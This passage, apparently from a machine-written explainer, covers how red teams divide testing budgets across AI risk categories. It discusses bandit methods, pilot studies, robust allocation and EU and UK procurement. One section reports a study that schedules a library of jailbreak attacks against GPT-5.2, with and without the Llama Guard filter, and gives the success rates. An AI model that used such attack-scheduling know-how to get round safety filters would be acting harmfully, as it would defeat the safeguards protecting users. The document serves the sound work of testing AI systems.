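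Looking one step further ahead solves this problem, but in others, the clues can be spread over many tests that are each uninformative alone. Golovin and Krause call such problems treasure hunts. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that without adaptive submodularity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best policy's value when there are many tests, even if the values of the tests add up.

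Teams can sometimes avoid the difficulty by rewarding information directly. Golovin and Krause give credit for each hypothesis that a test rules out, weighted by that hypothesis's probability, and show that this objective is adaptive submodular. The example has 12 equally likely hypotheses about where the failure is, and the diagnostic rules out 11 of them. A direct test rules out 11 if it succeeds and one if it fails, which averages 1.8, so a greedy rule with this objective chooses the diagnostic. If each diagnostic could only return yes or no, the rule would choose those that split the hypotheses most evenly, and four would be enough to identify the category.

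This objective assigns no value to the failure itself, so the team still has to decide when to stop gathering information and start using it. The team can compare the best plan with the diagnostic to the best plan without it, as it would for a shared tool.

### Learning or using what is known

Ordinary tests can pose the same problem. Suppose the team with ten safeguards also has a familiar category that reliably yields 0.06 findings per test. The adaptive greedy policy would use all 20 tests there, because 0.06 is more than the 0.05 findings expected from a first test of a safeguard. The team could expect 1.2 findings in total and would never learn whether any safeguard was weak. Testing the safeguards in turn would yield an expected 3.9 findings.

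Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and usually study it as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. One common method is Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each option and tests the option with the highest draw.

If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, an option's draws come from a Beta(s + 1, m + 1) distribution after s successes and m failures. Suppose option A has succeeded in 6 of 20 tests and option B has failed in its only two tests. B's distribution is still wide, so B has a 34% chance of drawing the higher value and getting the next test. If B had failed in 20 of 20 tests, that chance would be 0.4%. The method moves away from weak options gradually, as evidence against them accumulates.

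Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each of the ten safeguards, with a 10% chance of drawing 0.5 and a 90% chance of drawing zero. The chance that at least one safeguard gets 0.5 is 65%, so Thompson sampling tests a safeguard first 65% of the time and the familiar category first 35% of the time.

Thompson sampling suited the airline customer-service tests, where repeated failures earned full credit. A team that wants distinct findings should count a test as a success only if it reveals something new. Each option's success rate then falls as the team uses it up, so old results become misleading. Thompson sampling also doesn't solve the diagnostic problem, because a test that never produces a finding looks like a bad option even if it reveals a lot about the other options.

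Some methods do learn about one test from the results of another. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fitted a statistical model to past results and used it to predict how untested inputs would perform, based on their similarity to tested ones. The method then chose the most promising inputs, penalizing those that resembled failures it had already found. In one setting limited to 20,000 queries, it found more than three times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, and the failures were more varied. The target was BlenderBot, an early chatbot, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The similarity penalty has the same purpose as counting weaknesses instead of findings, because it stops the search from collecting many versions of the same failure.

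### When past results go out of date

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tests how much feedback helps when a team already has data from earlier attacks. The researchers had a library of 30 known attacks and allowed up to five attempts on each harmful request, stopping at the first success. They compared four ways to order the attacks. The simplest ranked them by their success rates on 50 other requests. The second also used a language model to judge, from a short description of each attack, which ones suited the request. The third, Thompson sampling, combined the past success rates with feedback from earlier requests. The fourth used all three kinds of information.

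The table shows how often at least one of the five attempts on GPT-5.2 succeeded, with and without Llama Guard, a model that screens for unsafe content.

| Information used | No added defence | Llama Guard added |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past rates and semantic guidance | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past rates and feedback | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Without Llama Guard as an added defence, the past ranking was already good and the other information hardly helped. With Llama Guard, the ranking was out of date. The previously most successful attack fell out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place rose to first. The success rate with the old ranking dropped from 77% to 19%, and guidance and feedback together raised it to 34.6%.

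Feedback can also make up for missing history. With no past data and no added defence, trying attacks in random order succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 64% for Thompson sampling. When the history is reliable, though, Thompson sampling can do worse than the past ranking, because it sometimes tries a worse attack to learn about it. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attempt succeeded on 92% of requests with the past ranking and on 86% with Thompson sampling.

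The method in this study fixes the order of attacks before each request, so feedback from a failed first attempt doesn't change what it tries second. The feedback only affects later requests, which makes the results depend on the order of the requests. Across five orders, the success rate of Thompson sampling varied by two to eight percentage points, depending on the model and defence.

The study orders attacks within a library and allows every request up to five attempts, but it doesn't divide a budget among categories. It suggests that a team should be careful with return curves from an earlier version of a system, since a single new defence can change which options are worth funding.

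### Adapting to measure or compare

Results can also guide spending when the goal is measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab describes adaptive adversarial testing, which borrows from school tests that adjust their difficulty to each student's answers. In its statistical model, an item is most informative when the system has an even chance of resisting it. If two items are otherwise alike, one that the system resists half the time is about five times as informative as one it resists 95% of the time, so a robust system should soon get harder items.

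*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to competitions between translation systems, where human judges score the output. Judges normally score every system on the same number of items, although most people mainly want to know which systems are best. In the paper's method, judges first score each system on five items. Each later evaluation goes to a system chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down the current ranking. With 15 systems, the leader gets about 30% of the later evaluations and the last system gets 2%.

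These proportions come from a calculation much like Neyman allocation. If the error in a system's score has weight ω, the weighted sum of variances is smallest when the system's number of items is proportional to √ω. Zouhar and colleagues give the kth-ranked system a weight of 1/k², so its share of the evaluations is proportional to 1/k. The calculation assumes that all systems' scores vary equally, which isn't quite true of their data.

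A simulation compared adaptive allocation with an equal split on 37 past competitions with 290,000 human evaluations. The rank correlation used to score them gives more weight to the top places, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.951 for adaptive allocation and 0.924 for an equal split. The organisers of WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the data, adopted adaptive allocation for their 2026 human evaluation.

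An idealised greedy method given every score in advance also reached 0.951. Zouhar and colleagues note that this objective isn't submodular, and that greedy choices can be arbitrarily worse than the best ones in specially constructed cases. The good results are therefore evidence about translation competitions and don't guarantee that greedy selection will work well elsewhere.

Adaptive testing can also distort comparisons. When the items ran from easy to hard, the adaptive method's correlation fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 of an equal split. The leading systems had gone further down the list and faced harder items, which lowered their averages. Correcting for each item's estimated difficulty raised the correlation to 0.903. A red team faces the same risk if it puts more effort into some categories and then compares raw success rates, because those categories may also have faced stronger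 attacks.

### When the target changes during testing

Developers often repair weaknesses while testing continues. Golovin and Krause point out that adaptive submodularity doesn't directly cover cases where choosing a test can change the state of what it tests. Their theory assumes that each safeguard is weak or sound from the start and that testing only reveals which it is. If a finding leads to a repair, the value of later tests depends on the order of the work as well as on which tests the team has run.

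In the example with ten safeguards, suppose the developers repair each weak safeguard completely as soon as the team reports a hit. Testing that safeguard again would yield nothing, so the team should move on. Each safeguard can produce at most one finding, so the expected total falls from 3.9 to 0.76, the same as when the team counts only detected weaknesses.

Real repairs may be incomplete. If a repaired safeguard is still weak with probability r, testing it again has an expected gain of 0.5r, compared with 0.05 for a safeguard the team hasn't tested. The team should therefore retest the repaired safeguard if r is above 10%. The AI Security Institute's doubts about the repairs to GPT-5.6 suggest that r can exceed 10%.

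One practical solution is to work in rounds. The developers keep the system unchanged during each round and make repairs between rounds. The usual methods then apply within each round, but known weaknesses remain unfixed for longer. This may be acceptable before release but not for a system that people are already using.

If the system has to keep changing, a team using Thompson sampling can give old results less weight. For example, it could multiply all its counts of successes and failures by 0.9 after each test, so that a result from ten tests ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The estimates follow changes more quickly but are less precise because they rest on fewer results. When the team knows that a repair affected only one category, it can reset the estimate for that category and keep the rest.

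## How would a testing team divide an actual budget?

A team with a real budget has to supply what the examples so far took for granted, such as the value of a finding and the return curve of each category. CSET notes that red-teaming practices vary widely and that few standards exist, so there is no settled procedure to follow. The methods described so far suggest this order of work:

1. Decide what counts as value and how to weight different harms.
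2. Set minimum spending for the categories that the team has to cover.
3. Run a small pilot, with two equal slices of work in each category.
4. Fit a return curve to each category's results.
5. Check whether second slices earned less than first ones, and whether work in one category changed the results in another.
6. Choose the method that fits the answers.
7. Hold back a reserve for following up results.
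8. Spend the rest in rounds and re-estimate the curves after each one.
9. Before each round, compare the plan with an equal split, and keep the equal split if the plan is only better under optimistic assumptions.

### Weighing one harm against another

The team should set its weights before the pilot, so that early results don't influence them. Developers often rate a risk with a label such as "moderate" or "critical", but an allocation method needs numbers it can add up. Someone therefore has to decide how many privacy leaks matter as much as one serious cyber failure.

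Small disagreements about the weights have a limited effect on the plan. In the earlier example of equal marginal returns, a team divided 100 hours among three categories with 40, 30 and 20 hidden failures. The best plan gave them 39.8, 40.3 and 19.9 hours. The hours depend on the logarithm of each weight, so doubling the value of a finding in category B adds only about 12 hours there. But if a finding in B counts a hundred times as much as one elsewhere, B receives the entire budget.

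### Minimum spending

A team may want to prevent this by guaranteeing some categories a minimum, and outside rules may require it to cover them anyway. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign it must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
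- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other large-scale risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

The code sets no budget shares. It requires adequate staff, computing power and engineering support, and gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum period for most risks and evaluation methods. This period is elapsed time rather than hours of work, and teams can test several categories in parallel, so a developer still has to translate the code's requirements into minimum hours or money.

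The 63% guarantee still holds when the budget includes required minimums. Let u be the list of minimums and y the spending on top of them. The total value is then g(y) = f(u + y), and g is monotone and DR-submodular if f is. Continuous greedy can therefore start at u and divide only the remaining money. Bian and colleagues use this change of starting point, and their bound includes a term for the value at the start.

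The gap to the optimum is f(x\*) − f(u) at first, where x\* is the best allocation that meets the minimums. With thin slices, at most 1/e of this gap remains at the end, so

f(x_K) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · f(x\*) + (1/e) · f(u) − L/(2K).

The team will get at least 63% of the optimal value plus 37% of the value already gained from the minimums, less the usual error from allocating the budget in large increments.

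Suppose a rule requires 30 hours for category C in the 100-hour example. Those hours produce 19.0 expected findings, and the best plan that includes them produces 69.6. The guarantee is then 51.0 findings, or 73% of that optimum. But the rule also lowers the optimum from 70.8 findings to 69.6. The guarantee doesn't cover this loss, because it is relative to the best plan that obeys the rule.

### What a pilot can show

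Suppose the team spends two five-hour slices on each of the three categories in the pilot. If the results followed the true curves, rounded to whole findings, the team would see the following.

| Category | First five hours | Second five hours | Estimated hidden failures | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 40.5 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 21.3 | 20 |

The estimates assume that the curves are exponential, as the true ones are, so each slice yields a fixed fraction of the previous slice's findings. In A that fraction is 7/9, and dividing the first slice's findings by 1 − 7/9 gives 40.5 failures in total. In B, rounding alone nearly halves the estimate. If the team had found three failures in each slice of B, the formula would give no finite answer because the returns would not appear to fall.

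If the second slice of the budget yields more than the first, the testers may be learning, or they may simply have finished setting up. With counts this small, the difference may also be chance. The team should ask the testers what happened before it chooses a different kind of curve.

The pilot can also provide a first check of whether work in one category affects results in another. Half of the testers could work on cyber misuse first and privacy second, while the other half work in the opposite order. If testers find more privacy failures after working on cyber misuse, the earlier work may be helping. If testers keep finding the same failures in both categories, the categories overlap.

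Using the wrong tool in a pilot can also make a vulnerable category appear to have almost no failures. A CSET review of 23 red-teaming resources found that benchmark-style tools come with a fixed threat model. For example, a tool that hides malicious instructions in emails doesn't fully represent the risk that an assistant will destroy digital infrastructure on its own.

### What a wrong estimate costs

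Suppose the team gets everything right except the number of failures in B, which it estimates at 15 instead of 30. It would give the three categories 47.7, 28.4 and 23.9 hours. Under the true curves, this plan yields 69.7 findings, compared with 70.8 for the best plan and 68.7 for an equal split. The mistake moves 12 hours out of B but loses only about one finding, because marginal returns are nearly equal around the optimum. Any estimate for B between 12 and 75 would give a better plan than the equal split.

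An estimate of zero does far more damage. The team would then spend nothing on B and find 57.9 failures, well below the total from an equal split. A very short pilot can easily give this estimate. Two hours of testing in B would find no failures 22% of the time, while ten hours would almost always find at least one.

One precaution is to move the plan halfway towards an equal split.

| Estimated failures in B (truth: 30) | Findings with the fitted plan | Findings with the halfway plan |
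|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| 0 | 57.9 | 66.2 |

The precaution costs 0.6 findings if the estimate is right and saves 8.4 if it is zero.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) provides similar evidence for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. With normally distributed results and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50 people, the range narrows to 0.81–1.23.

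Cai and Rafi then looked at the first ten completed experiments in an economics registry and found that outcomes in the two groups often varied by similar amounts. Extreme results make small pilots even less reliable. In simulations, the best compromise was a rule that pulls the allocation towards an equal split. Their work is about measuring an average effect, so the thresholds don't carry over to counting failures, but there too a team can trust a small pilot too much.

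Pulling the plan towards an equal split doesn't help if a category has a threshold. In the earlier example, category A produced nothing for 60 hours and then one finding per hour, while category B could never yield more than five. After a pilot of ten hours in each, the team would have no findings in A and about two in B. Spending the remaining 80 hours on B would bring the total to about five findings, while spending them on A would bring it to about 32. An equal split would give A only 50 hours, ten short of its threshold, so the team would still find nothing there.

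The team cannot tell from the pilot's counts whether this category has nothing to find or its set-up is just unfinished. It has to ask how long the set-up will take and check progress directly, for example by seeing whether the test environment is running. Until the set-up is done, it should record "no findings yet, set-up unfinished" instead of a return of zero.

### Planning for uncertain success rates

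A range of possible success rates is safer than a single estimate. Staib and Jegelka build such a range from observed successes and failures. If every rate is equally plausible at first, the expected rate after s successes in n tries is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A category with no successes in 20 tries has an expected rate of 4.5%, so testing it further still has some expected value.

They then choose the allocation with the best result under the worst plausible rates. If each rate can fall independently of the others, the worst case is every rate at its lowest. Since that is very pessimistic, Staib and Jegelka also limit how far the rates can fall in total, so the worst case may lower some of them a lot or all of them a little. The method finds the allowed rates that give the current plan its worst result, moves money to where it helps most under those rates, and repeats. Each round also gives an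 upper limit on the best worst-case result, so the planner can tell when further improvement would be small.

In an invented example, categories A and B each contain ten undiscovered failures, and the team's best estimate is that a day of work on either category has a 20% chance of exposing any given failure in it. The estimate for A is reliable, but the true chance in B could be as low as 5%.

| Budget | Plan based on best estimates | Plan for the worst case |
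|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 for A, 5 for B | 7.2 for A, 2.8 for B |
| 40 days | 20 for A, 20 for B | 12.8 for A, 27.2 for B |

A team following the cautious plan avoids B if it has ten days, because time there may produce little, but favours B if it has 40, because A will be nearly exhausted and B may need much more work. The ten-day plan could be a mistake for a safety team, because it guards against a low number of findings but neglects the category the team knows least about. A team that cares about both the number of findings and its knowledge of the system can add a minimum for B.

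In Staib and Jegelka's experiments, robust planning mattered most when the budget was small. On a small artificial problem, the robust plan did far better in the worst case than plans based on average rates, some of which achieved nothing. With a larger budget, a plan that maximised the expected result did nearly as well. On the advertising data with 10,475 customers, the robust plan typically influenced 100 to 500 more people in the worst case than a plan that treated the estimates as exact. They had to make up the success rates for this test, so the results show how the method behaves, not how uncertain real rates are.

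### Paying for the pilot

The pilot uses part of the testing budget, but its findings count too. In the 100-hour example, a pilot of ten hours in each category fits within the best plan, which spends more than ten hours on each. The team only has to subtract the pilot hours from each category's planned hours. A pilot of thirty hours in each would be too long, because C would receive ten hours more than it should, and even perfect planning of the last ten hours couldn't raise the total above 69.6.

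Pilots use more of the budget when there are many categories. With 12 categories and 100 hours, a five-hour pilot in each takes 60% of the budget. If half of the categories turn out to be empty, the team has spent 30 hours ruling them out. The team can save time by piloting only categories where the result could change the plan and using records from earlier systems for the others, unless a new defence has made those records out of date.

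### Choosing a method and keeping a reserve

The checks in step 5 determine the method.

| What the team learns | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Returns fall and tries are independent | Convex solver, or equal marginal returns if the categories don't overlap |
| Fixed suites overlap | Greedy selection, or continuous greedy if there are rules about which suites can go together |
| A category needs set-up time | Block greedy, or dynamic programming if the categories are separate |
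| One category helps another | Merge the two, or compare the best plans with and without the shared work |
| Early results show where to look next | A policy that moves testers as results arrive |

If categories are separate and their curves keep falling, the team loses nothing by holding back a reserve, as long as it uses the reserve before the deadline. The best plan for the first 80 hours of the example gives the categories 34.1, 28.9 and 17.0 hours. If nothing surprising happens, the other 20 hours bring each category up to its share in the 100-hour plan. Otherwise, the team can use them to confirm a doubtful finding, test a repair or search for related failures.

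How much of the budget to hold back depends on how much the team can learn from early results. In the example with ten safeguards, checking the results once, halfway through, nearly tripled the expected findings, which would justify reserving half the budget. A reserve is less useful for fixed test suites whose results are already well known.

The automated red-teaming of Zhang and colleagues likewise gathers broad evidence first, then uses more of its remaining rounds on categories that produce failures. A team that wants distinct findings should instead favour categories where many findings have turned up exactly once.

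### How institutions divide their budgets

The clearest public example of a budget divided by risk comes from the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts, called lots, worth up to €9.08 million in total, for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the amount for each lot.

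| Lot | Amount (million euros) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | 1.80 | 20% |
| Cyber offence | 2.00 | 22% |
| Loss of control | 1.80 | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 | 13% |
| Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | 12% |

The five risk lots total €8 million, so an equal split would give each €1.6 million. The actual amounts are all within 25% of that. The sixth lot pays for a tool that can serve several categories.

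Besides testing, these amounts pay for workshops on how each risk could arise, new evaluation tools, reporting templates and regular briefings, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. The AI Office can order red-teaming and other services when it needs them, so it has some room to respond to results within a category. Moving money between categories is probably harder, since different contractors can win different lots. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN risks for three years and does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

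Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), by contrast, planned a contract for evaluations of advanced models that isn't divided into lots. In a notice to possible suppliers, it estimated £19.5 million for work on subjects including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, safeguards, criminal misuse and persuasion. Having no lots could make it easier to move money to a subject that needs more work, although the notice doesn't show whether officials intend to do so.

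OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for customers, recommends evaluations to check that a system behaves as intended and red-teaming to see how it responds to abuse. It adds that mature programmes often use both, but gives no rule for dividing money between them. No AI company appears to have published the share of its testing budget that goes to each category.

The EU code comes closest to describing an adaptive process. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training, and increase the breadth or depth of their assessment depending on the results. A full assessment must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code doesn't specify how much a result should change the budget.

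### When developers know what testers will check

Return curves describe a system as it is, but developers can change the system if they know where testers will look. A developer that expects thorough cyber tests and no privacy tests has a reason to repair cyber failures first. That is useful if cyber failures are the most harmful, but the test results will then make the system look safer than it is. A team that allocates its budget based on past findings may also keep testing categories the developer has already repaired.

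Choosing categories at random can spread the pressure to make repairs across all of them, but only if failing a test costs the developer enough. In an invented example, 12 categories each contain a failure, and the testers can check four thoroughly. Repairing a category costs the developer €1 million, and each failure the testers find costs it €2 million.

| How testers choose four categories | Chance that a given category in the draw is tested | Categories the developer repairs |
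|---|---|---|
| Announce them in advance | 100% | 4 |
| Draw them from all 12 | 33% | 0 |
| Draw them from an announced list of seven | 57% | 7 |

When the testers draw from all 12 categories, leaving one unrepaired costs the developer €0.67 million on average, which is less than repairing it. When they draw from a list of seven, it costs €1.14 million, so repairing all seven is cheaper. If each failure the testers found cost the developer €4 million, drawing from all 12 would be enough to make the developer repair everything. The number of categories to draw from therefore depends on how much a discovered failure costs the developer. If the testers use a short list, they should leave off the least harmful categories.

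Random checks reduce the expected number of findings only slightly when returns fall smoothly. In the 100-hour example, a team that divided 90 hours optimally and spent the last ten in a category drawn at random would expect 70.3 findings instead of 70.8. The loss is much larger if categories need set-up time, because ten hours in the category with a 60-hour threshold would be wasted. In that case, the team has to draw complete blocks of work. It also needs tools and experts ready for every category that might come up, including those it doesn't end up testing.

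A team that rotates the categories from one release to the next eventually covers all of them, but a developer can predict the order unless the team keeps it secret. Rotation also makes it harder to compare releases, since a change in the results may come from a change in the tests. A team can keep a fixed set of tests for comparison and rotate the rest.

Keeping the test items secret solves part of the problem without changing the allocation. The AI Office's contractors will develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, even though the risk categories are public. The EU code also forbids developers from training their models on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. A developer can still prepare for cyber testing in general, but it can't improve its results by fixing only the items on the test. However, outside researchers can't check the quality of a private test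 or reproduce its results.
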